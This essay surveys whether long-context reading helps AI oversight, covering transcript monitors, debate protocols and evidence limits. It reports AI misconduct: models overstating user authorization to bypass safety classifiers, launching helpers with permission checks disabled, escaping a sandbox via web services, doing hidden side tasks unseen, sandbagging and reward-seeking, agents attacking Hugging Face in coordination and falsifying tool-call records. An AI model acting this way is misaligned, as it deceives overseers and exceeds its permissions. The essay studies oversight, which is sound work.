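More reasoning before the answer can also help. A reasoning model writes intermediate notes, which are then near the end of its input when it writes the answer. On MRCR, it can list the opening line of each tapir poem in order and count to the sixth. On GraphWalks, it can write down the nodes it has reached after each step. These notes turn one difficult search across a million tokens into several easier ones. Reciting the evidence before answering helped Mistral-7B in a similar way in Du and colleagues' experiment.

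Reasoning costs extra, but less than reading the transcript. GPT-6 Astra's list price for reading a 500,000-token transcript is $10, including OpenAI's surcharge for long requests. At the standard output price, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would add $1. However, OpenAI's published scores are the best a model reached at any level of reasoning effort, so a monitor run at a lower setting to save money may not match them.

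Changes to attention could help with dilution, but the evidence that they would be enough is weaker. Sharpening the attention scores recovered only a small part of the accuracy that Gollapudi and colleagues' model had lost on long inputs. A model trained from the start with a different form of attention might do much better.

### Who thinks the problem is nearly solved

Few people have argued in print that long-context reading is close to solved. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) came closest in *GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day the model was released. He had not yet tried the model, but after quoting its MRCR scores he wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long-context processing.

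Laboratories that publish high long-context scores don't necessarily believe that better models will solve the problem. Anthropic's engineers argued against waiting for larger context windows in a September 2025 article quoted in *Long Context Benchmarks*. They expected irrelevant or polluting text to cause problems in windows of every size for the foreseeable future. Opus 4.6 came out five months later and scored four times as high on MRCR as its predecessor in the survey, so long-context retrieval, at least, improved faster than their warning might suggest. The claim that models can't find things in a million tokens may therefore be true of some models and not others.

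### Finding what nobody has described

The main objection is that finding a requested item is a different task from noticing a problem. In MRCR, the final request identifies a poem by its subject, type of writing and number. The poem is certain to be there, and the model can recognize it without judging whether anything about it is good or bad. GraphWalks requires more work but gives an exact rule for what counts. A monitor usually gets only a general description, such as "actions the user did not authorize", and has to work out what fits it in each transcript.

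Whether an agent's action is appropriate often depends on text far from it in the transcript. Suppose an agent deletes a directory called "old_results". This may be what the user wanted if they had asked it to free up disk space, but it is a serious mistake if they said 400,000 tokens earlier that another team still needed the old results. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that examines the command closely but doesn't connect it to the earlier message will get one of them wrong.

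According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In some cases it did this by overstating what the user had authorized. To notice that, a monitor has to compare the model's account of its permission with what the user wrote. Anthropic says that these cases, together with some in which the model launched helpers with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The figure covers only what the monitoring caught, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

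Two harmless-looking actions can also add up to a harmful one, as when an agent reads a password file and later sends a message to an outside address. A transcript with 500 actions contains 124,750 pairs of actions, and one with 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. A model has to notice the pair that matters without anyone pointing to it, though it doesn't have to check every pair one by one. MRCR doesn't reproduce this growth in the number of pairs, because it has eight needles however long the input gets.

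Sometimes the problem is a step the agent skipped, such as running the tests or asking for approval before publishing its work. Attention can pick out text that resembles what the monitor is looking for, but it can't pick out a step that isn't in the transcript. The monitor has to know that the step should have happened, work out where, and check that it didn't happen anywhere else. It can do this by reasoning through a list of the required steps and searching for each one, provided it knows what they are.

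### Establishing that nothing is wrong

Most transcripts an overseer reads contain no serious problem, and the overseer should report that it found none. MRCR doesn't test this, because every question has an answer in the text. A model can always return its best guess without lowering its MRCR score, but a monitor that always reported its best guess at a problem would flag every transcript. A high MRCR score is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor has a low false positive rate.

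Longer transcripts make false alarms more likely, even if the monitor reads them perfectly. If a monitor judges each action separately and mistakes one harmless action in 1,000 for a harmful one, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless transcript of $n$ actions with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. The last column of the table gives the error rate per action that would keep false alarms to 2% of harmless transcripts.

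| Actions in the transcript | Chance of a false alarm | Error rate needed for 2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1 in 250,000 |

Real mistakes are probably not independent. A monitor that understands why an agent edits one configuration file will probably accept the next 50 edits too, so the true figures should rise more slowly. But as transcripts get longer, the operator still has to either accept more false alarms or set a stricter standard for flagging, which lets through some real problems that the monitor would have flagged in a short transcript. More context capacity doesn't remove this trade-off. Future models may well also judge each action better, which would ease the trade-off, but retrieval scores don't measure that judgment.

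### How much the retrieval gains are worth to an overseer

The gains still have value despite this objection. A monitor can't judge an action against an instruction it hasn't found, and Veseli and colleagues' results suggest that many apparent reasoning failures begin as failures to find the facts. An operator can also turn part of the job into requested retrieval by telling the monitor to list every deleted file or every message to an outside address and then judge each one.

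Anthropic did something similar when it tested Fable 5.1, with web access, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. It blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 5 review all the transcripts for signs that the model had found answers on such sites anyway, and marked confirmed cases wrong. The reviewer's instructions described the problem precisely, so better retrieval should help with this task.

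The same system card reports that, in internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could pass its own code through public web services. The code then ran outside the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and could make any web request. Anthropic then restricted the tool. A reviewer instructed to look only for copied exam answers would have had no reason to mention this problem, even if it could read a million tokens well.

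ProgramBench, the only test in the long-context section of that system card, comes a little closer to open-ended work. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or tools that recover the original code. The programs range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite. More than 247,000 hidden tests check the results, so the agent must discover which details of the program's behavior matter. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did poorly on their own tests. On the rest, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%.

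Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding, because the sessions vary in length up to the full million tokens and the work resembles what customers do. The scores are good, but they don't show how much of the remaining 12% is due to length, since a model can also fail because it is bad at a particular kind of programming. The agent can also run the original program and compare its output with that of its own version, while a monitor reading a finished transcript has no similar way to check its verdict.

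A developer that upgrades its monitor and its agents together may get a better monitor but also agents that are harder to monitor. In tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

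## The view that a debate judge need read only a few bits

In the theory of debate, the judge doesn't have to read the whole text, as the overseer does in the previous two views. Two debaters who know the whole text argue until their disagreement comes down to one small claim, and the judge checks only that claim. If this works, a judge with a short context window could settle disputes about texts of almost any length, and how well the judge reads a million tokens would hardly matter.

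### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some limit. With a limit of 16, for example, the right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If the first debater, Alice, says seven, she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The second debater, Bob, picks the half where her count is wrong, and she has to split that half the same way.

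| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob challenges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 5. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If Alice had told the truth, she could have defended whichever half he chose. A dispute over 16 numbers takes four rounds to settle, compared with 20 rounds for about a million numbers and 30 for about a billion.

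A debate like this can be short because it is "unbranched", following one line through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. Outside mathematics, the method depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

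"AI safety via debate" also considers questions about material too big to show the judge, such as an enormous image. The debaters can reveal small parts of it, as long as they can't fake what they reveal. Khan and colleagues later used verified quotes for the same purpose. In a small test, the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't. However, the debaters saw the whole image and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, which is close to the perfect play that the theory requires.

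### How many bits the judge needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's workload in bits read. The debate query complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right answer, provided that the debater on the right side plays perfectly. The judge may read these bits from the transcript or the original input, and may choose each one based on those already read. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript, and unread bits don't add to the DQC.

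For inputs of $n$ bits, the main theorem is

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

The left side is PSPACE, except that the computer also gets some "advice", a text of limited length prepared beforehand that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. The right side is the set of questions that a debate judge can settle by reading at most a constant times $\log n$ bits, so doubling the input raises the limit by only a fixed number of bits. The equals sign means that a judge who reads that little can settle every question in this very broad class and none outside it.

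The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can read from at most 1,023 different positions across all possible debates. If each of a million input bits could change the answer, the judge must be able to read any of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most three.

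### Cross-examination, gate by gate

The upper limit comes from a method called cross-examination. It treats the question as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Any exact computation on inputs of a fixed length can take this form. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with the one that gives the answer.
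2. Bob accepts her list or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, some output in her list must be the first false one in the order of the computation. The inputs to that gate are all correct, so the output she lists can't follow from them, and Bob can name that gate. If every entry is true, every gate passes and Bob has nothing to name. Alice can't misstate the original input, because the judge can read it directly.

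Naming one gate out of $s$ takes $\log_2 s$ bits. To check the gate, the judge reads Alice's entry for its output and the values of its two inputs, which makes three more:

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(s) + 3.$$

With $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 to check it, for a total of 23. A circuit a thousand times larger adds only 10 bits. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, following the dispute down through the circuit one layer at a time, much as in the prime-counting debate, can require the judge to read up to 1,001 bits.

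Some problems in PSPACE may need circuits too large for anyone to write out, so in the proof the debaters argue over the judge's reasoning instead. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of manageable length. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take in deciding it, and Bob names one step as faulty. The real judge checks only that step.

According to the paper, a judge needs to read only around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic because the bound also depends on the size of the circuit. A circuit with $n^2$ gates would raise it to 43 bits. That is still very little to read, so the judge's context capacity would hardly matter if the rest of the theory held in practice.

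### Who does the reading instead

Under this theory, the debaters have to handle the long input instead of the judge. The transcript in the example still has over a million entries, and Bob has to find the false one. At one token per entry, the transcript would fill the context window of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, leaving no room for the circuit or for Bob's reasoning.

The argument can leave this out because it assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob never overlooks an error and Alice never makes one by accident. If an honest Alice instead gets one entry in a million wrong, she has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake over 1,048,576 entries. Bob can then win by pointing to that mistake, even if her final answer is right.

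Barnes and Christiano's later work and several theoretical papers have tried to relax this assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater with a realistic amount of computation can beat a dishonest debater with unlimited time, and that people need to make only a fixed number of judgments. In their example, a person would check a few sentences of a legal contract, however long the contract was. But the debaters must be able to write out the full argument, which may be very long, in steps that a person could check.

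Cross-examination also requires the computation to be exact, meaning that every step has one right output, and the judge must be able to check each step locally. Local checking also helps Bob, because he can go through a million gates one at a time. This takes a lot of computation, but he needs very little context capacity because he never has to read a long input.

Debaters can also narrow some disputes about ordinary text, though less easily. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it, and Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can then look up the version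 number without understanding the rest of the program.

The same approach could work for the agent that deleted "old_results" despite the user's earlier message. Bob would quote the command and that message, and Alice could quote any later message that gave permission. The judge would need to read only two or three passages from a transcript of perhaps 500,000 tokens. But Bob would first have to notice that two distant passages conflict, and he couldn't do that by checking each line in isolation.

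### Flaws that neither debater can locate

A more serious difficulty came up when people tried debate on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained an error, but neither could find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In one of their recipes, a dishonest debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then asserting both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true therefore can't tell which assertion to attack. The debater then splits both assertions in the same way, which gives four, of which exactly one is false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 assertions, only one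 of them false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a standard test shows, without revealing its factors, that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can choose a number X and assert that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false. But a debater who could reliably say which one, for every X, could factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being very hard.

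Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics arguments, because for every physics question they were studying, they could apparently build a dishonest argument they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. In both cases, one debater defends a long chain of steps, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right. A judge who rejects all such arguments will reject many true ones. In the honest argument trees they drew up, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

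A longer context window doesn't solve this problem, because Bob may have read every word of the argument and still be unable to work out which step is false. To the judge, this looks the same as a case where Bob could have recognized the flaw but overlooked it in a long transcript. Better long-context models would reduce only the second kind of failure.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify themselves. They point out that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their whole arguments for a model to check, and no complicated debate is needed. This removes much of debate's original appeal, which was that strong debaters could vouch for an argument too large for anyone to go through.

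### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim, and the human judge checks only the last claim. Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and the reward increases with the size of the error.

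Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 10 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks will probably be true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does this again, it will be off by about 1 point. In the older protocol, Alice won whenever Bob couldn't find her mistake, but in the newer one she gains very little from a mistake that she can't locate either.

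For a true argument to win, Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the chances of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. When these conditions fail, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he will also defeat some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety. Mathematical proofs are likely to be affected, since one wrong step can ruin them, and the paper suggests having software check those parts of an argument instead.

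The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. In the proof, the computation Bob may need grows by a factor of about eight with each additional part, or a factor of more than a billion for 10 parts. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. The corrected version, from July 2026, has three additional authors, who found and fixed the error.

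Those three and one of the original authors have since simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, Bob checks how delicately Alice's conclusion depends on its parts. If it depends on them too delicately, she loses at once. Otherwise, he challenges a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. This guarantee holds for each question, and Bob never has to know which part is false.

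How well this works depends on a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. If it is $\rho$, a random challenge to a false conclusion hits a false part at least one time in $\rho$. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. With 99 papers, the figures come out as follows:

| What Alice claims | Sensitivity | Chance of hitting a false part |
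|---|---:|---:|
| Most papers support the claim, and 66 of the 99 do | about 4 | about 1 in 4 |
| Most papers support the claim, and 50 of the 99 do | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 99 papers support the claim | 99 | 1 in 99 |

The chances multiply when the parts have parts of their own. With three levels and 99 parts at each split, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 throughout, a single run catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64, so about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. People would judge about 190 small claims, which is far more than 23 bits but still a tiny fraction of all the claims. If every part has to be true, a single run may catch the error only one time in 970,299, and the method doesn't reduce the amount people have to judge. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can draw on human judgment only by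 asking questions and receiving answers.

This is a problem for reviewing agent transcripts with random checks. A single unauthorized action makes the claim "the agent did nothing unauthorized" false, but in a transcript of 5,000 actions, a random challenge would find that action only one time in 5,000. Random checks work much better for a claim such as "most of the agent's edits were careful." A reviewer can reliably catch a single harmful action with few checks only if someone knows where to look.

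A second debater may not be necessary in the easier cases. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one untrusted model can convince a judge if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human answers behind it were wrong. The judge spot-checks some of the answers, and the smaller that share is, the more the judge has to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. But their method runs into the same obstacle when the result depends on every answer, because the judge would have to check them all.

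### When the debaters are unreliable readers

In cross-examination, the judge's recall can't be higher than Bob's. If Bob finds the false entry in 60% of the transcripts that contain one, a judge who never makes a mistake still catches only 60% of them. In the rest, Bob accepts the list or names a gate that is correct, and Alice wins just as she would if she were honest. So when Bob misses an error because the context is long, the judge confidently gives the wrong verdict after reading only 23 bits.

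False alarms are much less of a problem. If Bob accuses a correct gate, the judge checks it and dismisses the accusation. The judge would read at most 230 bits for ten accusations, so an operator could tell Bob to challenge anything that looks slightly suspicious. A lone monitor has no judge to dismiss its false alarms, and they multiply as transcripts grow. Debate has less of an advantage when an accusation is harder to check, as with a dispute over whether a vaguely worded message gave permission.

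An operator could also run several Bobs, since only one of them has to find the flaw. If three Bobs each caught 60% of the false transcripts and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 94%. But copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so the gain would probably be smaller. If Alice is another copy, she may also learn where the others read badly, and training that rewards her for winning would then encourage her to put flaws there.

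An early attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used small Llama models (1 billion to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about passages, often several thousand words long. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the provers learned very little. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator put nearly every claim at close to 50%, although its prompt contained the passage. The prover's smaller claims also drifted from the claim they were supposed to support.

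Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches, and say the models' size is not the only cause. But they didn't test larger models, so it's hard to tell how much size matters. They also kept the debates shallow and never tested deliberately hidden flaws. The result is better evidence that small models make poor estimators, even with passages that fill only a small part of a modern context window, than that stronger models would fail.

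## The view that evidence and instructions matter more than length

A monitor that read every token perfectly could still miss problems, because the transcript may not contain the evidence or the monitor may lack clear instructions for handling it. If most failures have these causes, longer context windows will help less than better records and clearer instructions. *The Oversight Gap* (Xin Xu, September 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Most of its tests use exchanges only two lines long, so length can't explain the monitors' failures on them.

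### Properties that show only in a comparison

Suppose a company suspects that a model holds back when it thinks someone is testing it. The company reads a transcript in which the model scores 60% on a test. The transcript would look the same whether 60% was the model's best effort or it could have scored 90%. To find out which is true, the company needs to run the same task again without the signs of a test.

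Computer scientists call this kind of property a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that it takes two runs to show a violation. Xu puts several safety concerns in this class, including deliberate underperformance, telling users what they want to hear, and leaking one customer's data to another.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with versions of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether training had taught the model to pursue whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. So they took a version from late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of it on different invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards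 finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's implied the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A monitor reading one of these transcripts could see the broken promise, but not that the model would probably have kept it if it had believed something else about the grader. The later version often stated its motive in its written reasoning, but a model can act on such a belief without writing it down.

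### The ceiling for a single transcript

Xu's main test case is the server described earlier, which may leak one customer's data to another. The ceiling of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$ on balanced accuracy comes from a short calculation. If $R$ is the monitor's recall and $F$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + 1 - F) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - F).$$

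TV is the largest value that $R - F$ can take under any rule for sorting the records. In plain words, it measures how different leaks look from harmless sessions. Here is how it works out when a user asks for a delivery address:

| TV | What a leak looks like | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Always another customer's address, as plausible as the right one | 50% |
| 0.5 | Half the time such an address, half the time something that can't be an address | 75% |
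| 1 | Always something that can't be an address, such as a blood type | 100% |

In the middle row, the best rule flags only the impossible addresses. It catches half the leaks and raises no false alarms, which gives an average of 75%.

A longer transcript raises the maximum achievable accuracy only if the extra text bears on the question, as a log of the server's database lookups might. Adding a million tokens of unrelated work would leave that maximum at 50%.

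### Naming what to check

Xu wrote 40 kinds of request for personal details, each with four interchangeable answers, and used a coin toss to choose which of two answers belonged to the user. Xu then set TV exactly by changing the share of leaks that showed the wrong kind of detail. Nine models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judged the exchanges.

With TV at 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. With TV at 1, every leak was as obvious as "your delivery address is O+", and a 20-line program that checked for impossible values scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. More capable models did not score noticeably higher, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a strong trend.

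The original prompt only told the model that it was the privacy monitor for a service with many customers and asked whether the session was safe to release. Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. The average score of the seven models that took both versions of the test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. With TV at 0, the same instruction made no real difference (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the bound requires. Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16 points, and more capable models might recover some of them.

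This is good evidence that a monitor can fail to use the evidence it has been given when its instruction is vague. But the result is less helpful to whoever has to write the instruction. Xu's added sentence names the one feature that identifies the leaks, and an operator who knew that feature could use the 20-line program instead. It is harder to write an instruction for a problem that nobody has anticipated.

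Xu ran into that case while building the test. Two leading models reviewed an early version and approved all 40 kinds of request as impossible to judge from a single exchange. They had very little to read, but both missed a flaw that was visible in it. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance just by being suspicious of large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

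### A second run and a rule for comparing

When TV is 0, the monitor needs evidence from outside the transcript. Xu supplied it by having the server answer the same request again with different data from the other customer present. If the stated value changes, the other customer's data must have affected the answer. Some monitors also got an explicit rule, which was to block the session if the two values differ and approve it if they match. The balanced accuracies were:

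| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

A monitor that sees only one run has nothing to compare it with, so in the top right cell Xu told it to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four possible values. The models usually repeated the value they had seen. Xu also let monitors answer that they could not verify a case, but they chose this answer only 12.6% of the time on cases that no one could have judged.

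The table supports the view on both evidence and instructions, since monitors did well only when they had the extra evidence and the rule together. The same approach worked less reliably on a second property, whether a model's verdict on a claim follows the opinion the user has expressed. With two runs and a rule, the average was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%), so a clear instruction doesn't always help.

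Second runs are also hard to use because a model words its answers differently each time, and an operator has to decide which differences count. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they treated any difference as suspicious, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions.

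Two runs won't be enough if the suspected change is in how often a model misbehaves. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 10-percentage-point change takes on the order of 100 runs under each condition, and detecting a 1-point change takes on the order of 10,000. A model can also recognize the second run as a check and behave well because of it.

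### Sessions of up to 64 turns

Xu then put the same exchange inside longer agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with tool calls and results before and after it and the requested detail at the midpoint. Monitors that saw one run scored between 49.6% and 50.3% on average at every length. This fits the view's prediction, because the monitors were already at chance, so length couldn't lower their scores and even perfect reading couldn't have raised them.

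Monitors given two runs and the rule averaged 90.0% on the two-line exchanges and 86.3% on the 16-turn sessions. Monitors given two runs but no rule averaged 65.8% and 55.9%. The rule therefore added 24 points on the short exchanges and 30 on the longer ones, which suggests that clear instructions matter more when there is more to read.

However, the averages combine very different results. Five of the seven monitors held steady or gained up to 9 points as sessions grew to 64 turns, while the other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points. Those two had been nearly perfect on short sessions and ended up barely better than chance, so their short-session scores did not predict the decline.

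These two monitors had all the evidence they needed and an exact rule for using it, but they still failed in long sessions. Good evidence and instructions therefore appear to be necessary but not sufficient, and an operator has to test each monitor at the lengths it will read. The test doesn't show how current models perform at those lengths, because its sessions were synthetic, 64 turns is short for an agent that works for hours, and its newest models date from 2025. The five steady monitors might fail at 1,000 turns, while newer ones might not.

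### Current models and real coding sessions

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested more recent models on more realistic material. One of their three tests uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor has to find that decision. In a further check, they mixed 50 of these sessions with 50 that contained no decision worth raising:

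| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 55% |

So all three were close to guessing. Sun and colleagues also traced where failures began. In the two tests that use code repositories, 69% to 81% of failures began after the monitor's input contained the necessary evidence. In the test that uses real sessions, all of them did.

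This is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that judgment matters more than reading, because a model can have evidence in its input without using it well. A fact overlooked in the middle of a long prompt would count here as a failure of judgment. The figure for real sessions was also nearly guaranteed, because the monitor always received the whole history.

Length did seem to matter. Sun and colleagues sorted the real sessions into thirds by length. The median length was about 9,500 tokens in the shortest third and 86,000 in the longest. Monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of sessions in the shortest third and 42.2% in the longest, although longer sessions may be harder for other reasons too.

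They then used software to group each user request in a history with the actions and replies that followed from it. This raised the score on the longest third by 10.8 points, closing less than half of its 24.5-point deficit. In the mixed set, it raised balanced accuracy to 55% for Luna, 64% for Kimi and 69% for GLM. Presenting the same evidence better helps, but long sessions remain harder than short ones.

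### Evidence spread over many transcripts

Sometimes the evidence exists, but no single transcript contains enough of it. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe attackers who split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and make each one in a separate session. Only the attacker remembers the earlier sessions. Xu, Stein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces* that a judge who reads transcripts one at a time provably misses such failures. They pooled evidence from 10 to 600 transcripts to detect distributed misuse and reward hacking.

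Pooling 600 transcripts makes context length matter again, but giving a monitor all the text may not help much. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A judge that read each session separately caught 14 of them, and one that read the full log caught 13. The full-log judge missed six attacks that the first judge caught, and caught five that the first judge missed. A third reader, given a limited selection of the material, caught two that both judges missed.

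Hills and colleagues (2026), whose work Xu also describes, found something similar when an agent spread an attack over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes helped cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest published review of this kind followed a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised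 message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

A single transcript was often enough to show wrongdoing. One agent wrote that the user had authorized it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. The coordination between agents was much harder to see. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which could look like a mistake to anyone who didn't know about the group. The investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, because the messages made little sense alone.

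The investigators also had to find out how much of the evidence they had. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3 to a transcript in the set. OpenAI traced 6 in a more detailed search, and estimated from a larger sample that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. Reading those transcripts more carefully could not have recovered the rest. OpenAI then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300, and this time the investigators matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

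Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them one context window at a time, in twelve sweeps that each looked for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. An earlier sweep for deception had missed that some agents were falsifying the records of their own tool calls. The investigators came across examples in follow-up work, ran a sweep specifically for tampering, and found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total.

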